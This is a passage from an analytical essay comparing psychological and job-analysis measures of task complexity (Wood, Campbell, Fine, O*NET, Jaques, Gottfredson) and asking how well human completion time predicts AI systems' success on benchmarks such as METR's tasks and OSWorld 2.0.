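The totals use the component and coordinative counts from the start of each task. Both tasks take four hours. The file reader is more complex on one dimension and less complex on the other two, so which task has the higher total depends on the weights. If dynamic complexity is left out, the two tasks tie when a dependency is weighted about one and a half times as heavily as a cue.

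Researchers use different weights. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared a dashboard with a chatbot for giving managers access to factory data. They gave each link between acts twice the weight of a cue, and credit Wood with the suggestion. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, also base their score on Wood's theory. They give half a point for each distinct act up to ten acts, one point for each cue per act up to five, between one and five points for coordination, and up to four for change. Under this scheme the file reader gets 8 points and the rota up to 15. They chose these values in pilot work because the totals spread well across simple, moderate and complex scenarios. That is a sensible way to build a sorting tool, but it isn't evidence of how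 many cues a link between acts is worth.

Many researchers avoid the choice by leaving out most of the theory. Goh and Pentland (2018) say in *Towards a dynamic theory of enacted complexity* that the most common approach is to count only the required acts. By that count, the file reader, with 20 acts, is more than three times as complex as the rota, with six.

Even the count of distinct acts depends on the analyst's judgment. Treating "write a routine for one record type" as a single act that the engineer repeats would cut the file reader's component score from 40 to 2. Treating each phone call as a distinct act, because each nurse needs different handling, would raise the rota's score. Hackman found the same problem in attempts to describe managers' jobs. Descriptions that are too concrete fit only one organization, while those that are too abstract no longer describe actual work.

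The example also clarifies METR's suggestion that AI agents have more trouble stringing steps together than with any single step. In Wood's terms, this is a claim about coordinative complexity, which human time tracks only to the extent that longer tasks have more dependencies between steps. METR's rule that a task must be hard to split up helps, because taken strictly it would break this file reader into twenty 12-minute tasks. But even among tasks that pass the rule, a long chain of loosely connected steps can take a person as long as a short chain in which every step affects every other.

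### Conflict, uncertainty and paths

Wood's counts leave out some of what makes the rota complex. The manager has to cover every shift, stay within the agency budget and treat people fairly, and each of these goals makes the others harder to meet. Campbell (1988) identified four attributes that make a task complex: several possible paths to the goal, several outcomes to achieve, conflict between the outcomes, and uncertain links between the performer's actions and their results. The rota has all four. There are also many ways to write the file reader, but that task has a single goal, and automatic checks remove most of the uncertainty. If the manager stopped caring about fairness, the rota task would lose much of its conflict, even though her acts and cues might stay the same.

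More paths don't always make a task more demanding, though. Discussing earlier work by Gill and Hicks, Figliè and colleagues give the example of a shopper choosing between two similarly rated pairs of headphones. The shopper can study a detailed comparison or flip a coin. When a task leaves that much freedom, the performer can choose a simpler version of it, so Figliè and colleagues advise experimenters to restrict that freedom where possible.

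Campbell also distinguished the complexity of the task itself from the complexity the performer experiences. For example, the same conflict between outcomes can bore an expert and make a beginner panic. Liu and Li kept this distinction in their 2012 review, where they sorted earlier definitions into three groups, based on the structure of the task, the mental resources it requires, or the interaction of task, environment and performer. They identified ten dimensions of complexity: size, variety, ambiguity, relationships, variability, unreliability, novelty, incongruity, action complexity and time pressure.

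Size, relationships and variability have rough counterparts in Wood's scheme, and incongruity is close to Campbell's conflict. Novelty is different because it depends on who does the task. Time pressure can change while the task's parts stay the same. For example, a rota due in an hour may involve the same acts as one due on Friday. The longer list covers more of what people mean when they call work complex, but it also includes some of what Hackman had tried to exclude.

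Haerem, Pentland and Miller (2015), in *Task Complexity*, returned to measuring complexity with a single number. They represent a task as a network, with lines from each act to the acts that can follow it, and count the paths through it. They think complexity should grow exponentially with the number of acts, rather than in proportion to it as in Wood's and Campbell's accounts.

The two invented tasks show how large the difference can be. Suppose that any of the rota's six acts can lead directly to any later one. A path from the first act to the last can include or bypass each of the four in between (some weekends need no agency staff), so there are 2⁴ = 16 paths. With the two extra acts after the fourth nurse's call, there are 2⁶ = 64, so increasing the number of acts by a third has quadrupled the number of paths. If the file reader's 20 routines lie side by side between a common start and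 finish, it has 20 paths, and each new record type adds only one. By this measure, the rota is less complex than the file reader at the start of the afternoon and three times as complex by the end.

The network also records who performs each act. If the manager's deputy could take over any of the four middle acts, each of those acts could be bypassed, done by the manager or done by the deputy, and the number of paths would rise from 16 to 3⁴ = 81. Sharing the work with the deputy might well get the rota finished sooner, but it also adds coordination, so complexity on this measure can rise while completion time falls.

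Path counting avoids Wood's weights, but only by assuming that every path has equal weight. It also requires knowing what the acts are. Goh and Pentland followed a studio for 15 months as it made a video game. The team's schedules yielded 2,803 tasks, but the researchers dropped 375 of them because nobody had acted on them. A count of required acts based on the plans would have included those 375. Goh and Pentland conclude that it is hard to justify separating the task from the people doing it in this kind of work, where both goals and means become clear only along the way. This limits Hackman's programme, though it applies less to METR's self-contained tasks than to the months-long projects that forecasters want to make claims about.

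### Complexity for whom?

Psychologists who study how people control simulated systems have tended to assume that more variables, or more relationships between them, make a system more complex. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, argue that the support for this assumption is circular, because researchers count any feature that goes along with poor performance as a source of complexity.

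Beckmann and Goode instead define complexity as the number of cues the performer must process in parallel. Under this definition, a system with many variables need not be complex if people can deal with them one at a time. To test this, they used existing data on 294 university students to compare how well the students controlled four systems with different numbers of variables and relationships. Neither the number of variables nor the number of relationships was a good indicator of complexity. The largest number of dependencies for any single output was more promising.

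The file reader and the rota can be compared in a similar way. No routine in the file reader depends on any other, so its worst point scores zero however many record types the format has. Publishing the rota depends on five earlier acts. This puts the two tasks in the same order as the coordinative index does, without weights.

The test still partly has the problem that Beckmann and Goode describe, because its evidence is students' performance. Unlike the practice they criticize, however, its prediction came from a theory about parallel processing. The test used only four systems, and the finding covers only systems with neutral labels, where students' prior knowledge could not help much.

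The theories differ most over whether complexity depends on prior knowledge. Cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of working memory in learning, says it does. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* uses the term element interactivity for the extent to which a learner must handle pieces of information together. This depends on both how the information fits together and what the learner already has in long-term memory. For example, someone who reads music sees a familiar four-note chord as one thing, while a beginner has to work out each note and how the notes fit together. Researchers can count the interacting pieces, but they have to estimate the learner's knowledge from tests or a teacher's judgement.

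Beckmann and Goode accept that knowledge lets people group several cues into one, but they interpret the result differently. In their view, people who do better than a task's complexity would predict were probably not carrying out the mental steps the researcher expected. For example, in experiments where participants control a system, some can get acceptable results by correcting whatever went wrong on the last move, without learning how the system works. Beckmann and Goode would say that the task is still as complex as it was, and that these participants avoided having to deal with its complexity.

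The two positions differ on why contractors were so much slower than maintainers at fixing METR's own code. In Wood's sense, the fixes were equally complex for both groups but more difficult for the contractors. In the sense of cognitive load theory, they were more complex for the contractors, who had to hold in mind many details that the maintainers knew as familiar patterns. Both theories predict that the maintainers will be faster, so we can't tell from the times which is right. But the choice affects how widely a complexity score applies. If complexity belongs to the task, analysts can score each task once and use the score for people and AI systems alike. If it depends on knowledge, a task's complexity is defined only for a particular performer, and a score worked out for people applies to an AI system only as far as the two know the same things.

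### How separable are the dimensions?

Wood's dimensions are conceptually distinct. An analyst can add independent acts to a task, make its existing acts depend on one another, or let its conditions change, each without doing the others. Whether the dimensions have distinct effects on performance is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. Haerem and colleagues examined more than 700 studies that cited Wood or Campbell and, according to Goh and Pentland, found only one, by Banker, Davis and Slaughter (1998), that had put all three of Wood's dimensions into measurable form.

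Experiments on component and coordinative complexity have mostly compared simple tasks with complex ones. In *How goals affect performance*, a Virginia Tech thesis, students predicted stock prices in versions of a task that differed in both kinds of complexity (226 students were in the final analysis). When both were low, students' confidence in their ability affected their performance directly, but in the more complex versions it affected performance through the goals they set themselves. The reported comparison groups the more complex versions together, so it doesn't show the separate effect of each dimension.

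Figliè and colleagues had 134 industrial decision-makers each complete three tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot reduced perceived mental workload overall and made people faster on the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as complexity rose. Neither tool made people consistently more accurate. The researchers kept dynamic complexity constant and varied the number of cues and the acts that people had to perform on them. With only three tasks arranged from simple to complex, this experiment also can't show whether the extra cues or the extra coordination caused the advantages to shrink.

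Doleh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how far the rival definitions agree. They had language models write 4,238 business scenarios at three levels of complexity, then scored each scenario by the theories of Wood, Campbell, and Liu and Li, and for element interactivity. Wood's score correlated at 0.64 with Campbell's and 0.83 with Liu and Li's, and Campbell's correlated at 0.81 with Liu and Li's. Element interactivity correlated at only about 0.3 with each of the other three. One factor accounted for 62.5% of the variance in the four scores, and a second for another 4.5%.

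There are good reasons to doubt that real work behaves like this. If it did, a single complexity score could replace the first three theories without much loss. A language model told to write a complex scenario will probably add acts, links and conflicts all at once, so the dimensions would rise together even if they were unrelated in actual jobs. Complexity also correlated with text length at 0.86 among scenarios of the same intended level. The confirmatory models fitted poorly, which Doleh and colleagues put down to having only four scores to fit. They also found that the element interactivity score was higher for simple scenarios than for complex ones and reversed it to agree with the theory, so its correlation of 0.3 with the other scores was −0.3 before the reversal.

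A composite score can work well when the tasks are all of one kind. Engineers developed TACOM to measure the complexity of emergency procedures in nuclear power plants. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity* lists its five parts: the amount of information, the logic of the steps, the number of actions, the level of system knowledge and the difficulty of the engineering decisions. In full-scale simulators, operators have made more errors and committed more unsafe acts on procedures with higher scores. Unlike most work, these procedures have a written list of steps, and the trained operators who follow them have fairly similar knowledge. TACOM's success supports using a composite score within one trade, but doesn't show that the same weights would suit software or hospital rotas.

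Psychologists have no agreed measure of total task complexity against which to check how long tasks take humans. They disagree about which dimensions to include, how to weight them, how finely to divide a task into acts, and whether the performer's knowledge belongs in the definition. They agree more broadly that complexity has more than one source, and that dependencies between the parts of a task add complexity that no count of the parts can capture. To find out whether AI systems respond to these sources separately, testers would need tasks that take humans equally long and differ in only one source.

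## Has job analysis ever managed with one scale?

Job analysis is the systematic description of what a job involves and what it requires of the worker. Employers need it to set pay, choose between applicants and plan training, so job analysts could not wait for psychologists to agree on a theory of complexity. Since the 1940s, analysts have rated jobs on dozens of scales and, for some purposes, on just one.

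### Data, people and things

Sidney Fine, a psychologist who worked on the US government's job classification, proposed three scales. In his functional job analysis, an analyst rates what a worker does with data, with people and with things. The U.S. Department of Labor (1991) gave each rating one digit in the code number of every job in its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Low digits stand for the more demanding work:

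| Digit | Data | People | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drawing new ideas from data | Mentoring | Setting machines up |
| 1 | Coordinating | Negotiating | Precision work |
| 2 | Analysing | Teaching | Running machines |
| 3 | Gathering and sorting | Supervising | Driving vehicles |
| 4 | Calculating | Entertaining | Working with hand tools |
| 5 | Copying | Persuading | Minding machines |
| 6 | Comparing | Talking or signalling | Loading and unloading machines |
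| 7 | – | Serving | Carrying and moving things |
| 8 | – | Following instructions, helping | – |

*Data-People-Things hierarchy*, a web page that reproduces these levels, describes work as more prescribed at the bottom of each column and more discretionary at the top.

An analyst might rate the software engineer's file reader as analysing data (2) and speaking with people (6), and the ward manager's rota as coordinating data (1) and negotiating with people (1). The two four-hour tasks are then one step apart on the data scale and five steps apart on the people scale. Steps on one scale can't be converted into steps on another, so the three digits don't show which difference is bigger. Even the order within a scale is debatable. For example, entertaining people ranks above persuading them, which places a nightclub comedian above a sales representative on the people scale.

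The Department of Labor nevertheless wrote that the ratings "express the total level of complexity of the job-worker situation". The National Academies' *Work, Jobs, and Occupations*, a review of the dictionary, objects that nobody had defined complexity, so it was unclear what a correct rating would be.

The scales grew out of the need to place job seekers after the Second World War, when many had little experience or out-of-date skills and officials had to match them to jobs by their potential. According to the National Academies, a research project began to study the dimensions of that potential in 1949, and the dictionary adopted the three scales in its 1965 edition. Separate ratings could help an official place someone who was good with people but poor with figures, because a total would have hidden how much of each a job required.

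### From 187 items to two questions

Ernest McCormick's Position Analysis Questionnaire (PAQ) divides work much more finely. Its 187 items cover where workers get their information, how they think, what they do physically, whom they deal with and the conditions they work in. According to the publisher's page, ERI's *Position Analysis Questionnaire*, an analyst reads the background material, watches the job, interviews people who do it and then rates how far each item applies. Depending on the item, the analyst uses one of six types of rating, which include how important an activity is, how likely it is to occur and how much time it takes.

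Ratings on many of the items rise and fall together from job to job. In *The Job Dimensions Underlying the Job Elements of the Position Analysis Questionnaire*, Marquardt and McCormick (1974) used principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated ratings with fewer combined scores. Their eight separate analyses produced 45 dimensions in total.

Analysts can still reduce the PAQ to one number when they need one. Mecham's Purdue dissertation, *The Synthetic Prediction of Personnel Test Requirements and Job Evaluation Points*, covers two such numbers, one for the test scores a job requires and one for the points that determine its pay. Each number needs its own weights because, for example, dangerous or unpleasant work may earn a job extra pay points without requiring a higher test score.

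O*NET, the online database that replaced the dictionary, has two ratings for most of the skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge it covers. Importance, on a five-point scale, is how much a skill matters to the job, and level, on a seven-point scale, is how much of it the job requires. *Importance*, by the labour-market data company Lightcast, gives the example of a registered nurse's knowledge of medicine, which has a level of 64 out of 100 and an importance of 84 because nurses don't need to know everything about medicine, but what they do need to know is vital to the job.

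Raters get examples to anchor the level scale. For speaking, O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* puts greeting tourists at 28, interviewing job applicants at 57 and arguing a case before the Supreme Court at 85, on a scale converted from seven points to 100. Each skill has its own examples, so a 57 for speaking isn't necessarily as demanding as a 57 for mathematics, and an occupation's average level across all its skills has no clear meaning. The examples also change. The current set in O*NET's *Level Scale Anchors* dates from October 2024, so analysts need to be careful when comparing levels from before and after that date.

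Rating the level of some job demands makes little sense. Eight analysts rate each occupation on 35 skills, and if at least six give a skill the lowest importance, O*NET flags its level as not relevant. For work styles, such as dependability, the questionnaire in use at the time of the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) covered only importance, although the prototype had also covered level.

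These ratings also describe whole occupations rather than individual tasks. A single speaking level covers a ward manager's phone calls, her staff appraisals and the hours when she doesn't speak to anyone. This makes the ratings awkward to use for researchers who build AI tests from O*NET's lists of tasks.

### Time-span of discretion

In the 1950s, Elliott Jaques tried to measure the size of a job by time alone. He was a consultant to Glacier Metal, a British engineering firm with recurring disputes over who should earn more than whom, and he wanted an objective measure. He proposed the time-span of discretion, which is the longest time a manager leaves the holder of a job to use their own judgement before reviewing the result.

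An interviewer gets this figure mainly from the manager. She asks what assignments he gives the job holder and when he expects each to be finished, checks the answers against real cases, and uses the time allowed for the longest assignment. For jobs made up of many short tasks, Jaques asked how long slightly substandard work could go on before the manager would notice.

Getting reliable answers takes practice. In the Global Organization Design Society's recorded talk *Time Span of Discretion and Levels of Work*, a speaker trained in the method calls it "an extremely recondite area". David Billis and a colleague developed a simpler way to define levels that managers might find easier to grasp.

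Jaques thought that jobs fall into distinct strata, with boundaries at the same points in every organization. Ivanov lists the first eight. The lowest runs from one day to three months, and the next from three months to a year. The later boundaries are at two, five, ten, twenty, fifty and a hundred years. From one year upwards, each stratum's upper limit is two to two and a half times its lower limit, so a step up multiplies the time, much as it does on METR's chart. According to the theory, most adults never get past the fourth stratum.

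The names are also similar, since Jaques later used "time-horizon" for the longest time-span a person could handle. But human time counts only the work, while time-span is how long someone relies on a worker's judgement without checking it, including all the waiting. Strictly, time-span belongs to a job rather than a task, but the two four-hour tasks show the difference. The engineer gets results from automatic checks within minutes, while the ward manager has to wait until Sunday night. A forester who spends a week planting trees may have to wait decades.

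Time-span also depends on the employer. If the hospital starts reviewing rotas every evening, the ward manager's judgement goes unchecked for hours instead of days, though the rota has the same acts, cues and dependencies. The human time needed for the task would barely change. METR's author couldn't say whether a system with a three-year time horizon would still need regular feedback from a manager, so its time-span in Jaques's sense could be a week or three years.

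Jaques's boldest claim was that time-span tracks what people privately consider fair pay. In *Interview Tom Foster (Management Skills Blog)* (Dr Lisa, 2008), Foster, an advocate of the theory, explains that the interviewer first discusses the work, then gets the person away from their co-workers and spouse, and only then asks what pay would be fair. Another advocate's blog, *its about time underachievers* (2008), calls the result Jaques's biggest finding. People in the same company tended to agree on fair pay for jobs with a given time-span, and the middle of the range rose exponentially from one stratum to the next, though pay varied widely within each.

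Independent evidence is more limited. Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, studied 152 public employees in two samples. The amount of work in a job predicted its actual pay, as Jaques had proposed, and people's idea of fair pay was stable over three months. Small studies elsewhere, including one of library staff, have found that time-span and felt-fair pay correlate highly. But people in senior jobs generally have long assignments, high status and high salaries. They may call a high salary fair because they are used to it, and a correlation can't rule that out. Time-span seems to be a decent indicator of rank in an ordinary hierarchy, but the evidence for universal strata, or for a special link between time-span and fairness, is much weaker.

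### The best case for one dimension

A stronger argument for a single scale comes from the many-dimensional systems. In *g, Jobs, and Life*, Gottfredson (2001) ran a principal components analysis on 32 PAQ dimensions and ratings of the aptitudes each occupation requires, covering most occupations in the American economy around 1970. The analysis produced ten factors, the largest of which she calls overall complexity. Jobs that scored high on it required people to use information from many sources, process it, make decisions and communicate them. They also required verbal and numerical aptitude.

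Gottfredson reads this factor as demand for *g*, or general intelligence, the common factor behind scores on different mental tests. She also cites Richard Arvey, who analysed 140 jobs in the petrochemical industry and found that a factor of judgement and reasoning separated them best. The jobs that scored highest on this factor required workers to learn new procedures quickly and deal with unexpected situations. Two different sets of jobs and ratings thus produced much the same leading dimension, which sociologists had also found in earlier work.

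However, nine other factors remain, including work with complex things, vigilance with machines and catering to people. The method makes its factors uncorrelated, so a job's complexity score doesn't predict its scores on the other nine.

It also matters that the analysis compares jobs, because employers decide which tasks go together in a job. They tend to give planning, advising and negotiating to the same people, so those demands will correlate across jobs even if they have little else in common. Gottfredson herself suggests that the hierarchy of occupations may have evolved to suit the range of human ability, as people grouped tasks into jobs that differ in how much thinking they require. If she is right, the dominant dimension partly reflects the workforce that employers had to hire from. Employers did not design those jobs around the strengths and weaknesses of AI systems, so an AI system's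 performance on one of a job's tasks may well not predict its performance on the others.

### Ability and performance

Gottfredson's factor comes from ratings of what jobs demand, which don't show whether it matters for how well people do the work. The classic evidence on that question is in Hunter and Hunter (1984), *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, which reports correlations between workers' scores on ability tests and their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. Personnel psychologists call such a correlation the validity of the test, a narrower idea than construct validity. The figures below come from the paper's reanalysis of thousands of studies that the psychologist Edwin Ghiselli had collected. The jobs are listed roughly from most to least complex, and psychomotor ability means coordination and dexterity.

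| Job family | Cognitive ability | Psychomotor ability | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | .53 | .26 | .53 |
| Clerk | .54 | .29 | .55 |
| Salesperson | .61 | .29 | .62 |
| Protective work | .42 | .26 | .43 |
| Service work | .48 | .27 | .49 |
| Trades and crafts | .46 | .34 | .50 |
| Elementary industrial work | .37 | .40 | .47 |
| Vehicle operator | .28 | .44 | .46 |
| Sales clerk | .27 | .17 | .28 |

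Cognitive ability generally predicts performance better in more complex jobs, though the order isn't perfect. A second set of 515 studies by the US Employment Service, which all used the same battery of tests, shows the same pattern. Hunter tried six major methods of job analysis on those data and found that complexity was the key dimension in every one. Fine's data scale captured most of that dimension. His things scale was useful only for identifying two small groups of industrial jobs, setting up machines and feeding them.

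So for this purpose researchers could nearly manage with one of Fine's three scales, but they used it to decide how to weight two different abilities, cognitive and psychomotor. Adding a psychomotor test raises the correlation only from .61 to .62 for salespeople, but from .28 to .46 for vehicle operators. Driving is near the bottom of the cognitive complexity scale, yet it still takes considerable psychomotor ability.

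Researchers disagree about the size of the coefficients. They can usually measure performance only for people who got the job, and those people differ less in ability than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Hunter and Hunter corrected for this, as most later researchers did. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that such corrections have been much too large. If an employer uses the test itself to hire the top half of applicants, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among applicants, and the correlation has to be raised by 67% to correct for this. But in most studies the workers were hired in some other way and took the test later. The spread of their scores is usually more than 90% of the spread among applicants, and the right correction is generally less than 10%.

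On these grounds, Sackett and colleagues lower the estimates for most selection methods by .10 to .20. Ones and a colleague defend the corrections in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* and reject the claim that the validity of cognitive ability is much lower than earlier reports had estimated. Cucina (2023) points out that the dispute goes back to the Employment Service data.

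The trend across jobs probably holds either way. Hunter and Hunter applied the same average correction for cognitive ability to every job family in the table. Removing it, using Hunter's estimated spread of 67%, lowers the figure for salespeople from .61 to about .46 and the figure for sales clerks from .27 to about .18. The gap between them shrinks a little in absolute terms but grows as a ratio. The trend would be in doubt only if the true corrections differed a lot between families, for instance because employers screen managers far more strictly than drivers.

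A correlation of .46 leaves most of the difference between workers unexplained, and some of the unexplained part is social. Gottfredson reports that intelligence is the best single predictor of core technical work, such as repairing an engine. It is less useful for predicting who will show leadership or be a helpful teammate, which personality predicts better. She proposes a second dimension for tasks, from instrumental to socioemotional. The ward manager's negotiations with tired nurses would be near the socioemotional end, and the file reader's work near the instrumental end.

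### Where one number was enough

Pay is the easiest case for a single scale, because a salary is one number. In the point system, as Texas Wesleyan University's *Terms to Remember* defines it, an employer gives each job points for how much it requires "compensable factors" such as skill and responsibility, and the total determines the job's grade. Someone has to choose the weights, as with Wood's three dimensions of complexity, but here the choice is partly a matter of policy. A hospital that decides to give night work more weight has changed what it rewards, without finding that the work is any more complex.

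Personnel selection can also rely on one dimension to a surprising extent. Employers have to rank applicants, and general cognitive ability helps predict performance in every job family. Gottfredson says that tests of special aptitudes seldom add much. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recall that Schmidt and Hunter's influential 1998 summary made cognitive ability the central predictor and listed what each other method added to it. Sackett and colleagues' own revised ranking puts structured interviews first.

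Cognitive ability, however, predicts success in training about equally well in all the job families that Hunter and Hunter discuss, with a correlation of around .55. A job's complexity therefore doesn't help to show where the test will better predict training success, or to decide what the training should cover. A bookkeeper and a paramedic might do work of similar complexity, but their training has almost nothing in common. Sanchez and Levine (2001), in *The analysis of work in the twentieth and twentyfirst centuries*, recommend judging data about work by how well they support the inferences people want to draw from them. By that standard, the same complexity score can be good enough for setting pay but useless for designing training.

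People who redesign jobs have a similar problem. Suppose two jobs have the same total score, one because it involves heavy lifting and the other because someone has to watch a screen all night. A hoist would improve the first job and shorter shifts would improve the second, but a redesigner couldn't tell that from the total.

Gottfredson ran into this limit in her own research on jobs, which she began partly to help people choose careers. Although she found one dominant dimension, she later recalled wanting to give counsellors a map with two, the level and the type of ability an occupation requires. A counsellor who knows only that a client can cope with moderately complex work cannot tell her whether to train as an electrician or a dental nurse.

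## Does human time predict what AI can do?

Human time can be judged by how well it predicts AI performance, much as personnel psychologists judge an ability test by how well it predicts job performance. If it is a good stand-in for difficulty, AI success rates should fall steeply as tasks take people longer. The evidence for this is strong on METR's own tasks, mixed on other benchmarks and weak in a large survey of tasks from ordinary jobs.

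### METR's own tasks

Kwa and colleagues compared the average success rate of all their models on each task with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Human time explained 83% of the variation in success between tasks, a correlation of about −0.9. By comparison, the highest correlation in Hunter and Hunter's table of ability tests and job performance was .62.

The correlation is strong partly because the tasks vary so much in length, from one second to thirty hours, a factor of more than 100,000. A wide range raises a correlation. Personnel research has the opposite problem, because it often studies only people who got the job, and their narrower range of ability lowers the correlation. Success also drops abruptly between the collection of tasks under a minute and the longer tasks. The short tasks are single steps and the longer ones are small projects, so length can't explain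 all of that drop.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, then tested how well human time predicts it. They compared the correlation with a threshold of 0.71, at which human time explains half the variation in difficulty. They judged human time a strong predictor across METR's tasks overall, but not among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with time.

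They also found evidence that results depend on more than the system, the task's human time and chance. If those were the only factors, a system's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but they do so 83% of the time. The all-or-nothing pattern in GPT-5's results is therefore common, and a task's human time gives only the odds that the runs will succeed rather than fail.

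### Nine other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading systems and some way to estimate how long people would take, and it ran almost no new tests. Some estimates were rough. For a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, METR assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest.

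Where METR had results for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard subsets, it could estimate each system's slope as well as its horizon. If more than half of the systems on a benchmark had slopes below 0.25, METR considered human time too weak a predictor and left the benchmark out of its main analysis. Doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28 at a slope of 0.25, compared with 1.82 at METR's usual slope of 0.6.

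Many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each system, which isn't enough to calculate both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and a system scores 27%. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is a little over three minutes. If the true slope were 0.2, the horizon would be 19 seconds. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut usually gave a horizon within 25% of the full method's, but the slope on those tasks is in fact about 0.6.

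Science questions, mathematics contests and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The pace varied a lot across tasks. Horizons doubled about every 3 months on the mock AIME but only about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. These levels are now out of date. Leading systems were far behind on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, in early 2025, but by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a version called OSWorld-Verified.

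This comparison is less useful as a test of human time than it looks. METR had no task-by-task results for the computer-use benchmarks, so the short horizons show that systems were bad at using computers, but not that longer computer tasks were harder for them. The self-driving figure comes from a different method. METR's finding that horizons grew at least exponentially everywhere covers only benchmarks that passed the 0.25 rule or lacked the data to apply it.

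The slopes METR could measure varied a lot. The steepest were on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but METR suspects that its harder problems are difficult for reasons that have little to do with length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict the failures of GPT-4 Turbo but hardly those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A relationship found with one generation of systems may therefore not hold for the next, although the GPQA data are noisy.

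Two substitutes for human time were worse predictors of AI success. The freelance price of a job had no significant relationship with success. The length of a video that a system had to answer questions about was also a weak predictor. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that trend would give it a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes. METR then ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of the video each question requires. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero.

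METR attributes the result to questions about long videos needing about as many steps as questions about short ones. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long they would take to answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against video length as a predictor than against human time. But it suggests that duration predicts failure only when longer tasks contain more steps that can go wrong.

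### Longer computer tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), released by XLANG Lab and its collaborators in June 2026, provides a more direct test. Its 108 computer tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, while those in the original OSWorld took people about two minutes. In one of the new tasks, an AI agent files an expense claim by matching receipts in an email account with bank charges, while a new email changes what the claim should include.

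Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of the new tasks. The new tasks are 48 times as long, or 5.6 doublings, and the log-odds of success fell by about 3.0. The slope between the two benchmarks is therefore about 0.5 per doubling, close to METR's 0.6. However, the new tasks also involve more applications and require the agent to find more information for itself, so we can't tell from two benchmarks how much of the fall is due to length.

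Success rates also fell as tasks got longer within the new benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No system in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer tasks. But these figures count only perfect results, and the average task has 27 checkpoints. If longer tasks have more checkpoints, that alone would make a perfect result less likely.

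With partial credit, the pattern is weaker. The researchers labelled a task hard for AI if five systems earned less than 30% of the available credit on average. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76% were hard for AI, but so were 44% of those that take under half an hour. Only 11% of the short tasks were easy for AI. The percentages would fit as few as nine short tasks, so the exact figures don't mean much.

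Human time was a better guide to how many steps the agents took than to whether they succeeded. The agents took 150 steps or fewer in 21% of cases on the short tasks, but in none on the long tasks. The share of cases that took between 301 and 450 steps rose from 19% on the short tasks to 43% on the long ones. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that effort grows with human time but that human time doesn't fully predict success, partly because some tasks that are quick for humans require abilities the agents lack, such as closing a pop-up that keeps moving.

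The low success rate on short tasks is perhaps the bigger problem for a single scale. Opus 4.7 failed about four in five computer tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, even though the earlier Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Even if human time ranks tasks well within each kind of work, an hour-long task of one kind can be much harder for AI than an hour-long task of another.

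### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

The largest study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), covers far more kinds of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues started from O*NET's task lists, used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and then had GPT-5 write realistic examples of them, each about 150 words long. The survey so far covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

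In one example, which resembles the ward rota, a hotel manager has to staff a busy weekend with two housekeepers off sick, a wedding on Saturday night and a cap on total hours. Unlike the ward manager, the AI system gets every fact it needs in advance, and no staff call back to refuse a shift.

The researchers gave the examples to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and five models answered each one. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager could use the answer as is, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were at least 7, about 50% were at least 8, and 27% were 9. The same people estimated how long the work would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and one task in ten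 had an estimate of more than 25 hours.

Success fell only slightly as human time increased. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of a usable answer by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. The decline was no steeper when only answers rated 8 or 9 were counted.

The paper contrasts two patterns of automation. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a certain length, and then at longer ones. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at tasks of all lengths. The flat slope supports the rising tide for these tasks, and so does the finding that success rates rose by about the same amount on short and long tasks between older and newer models.

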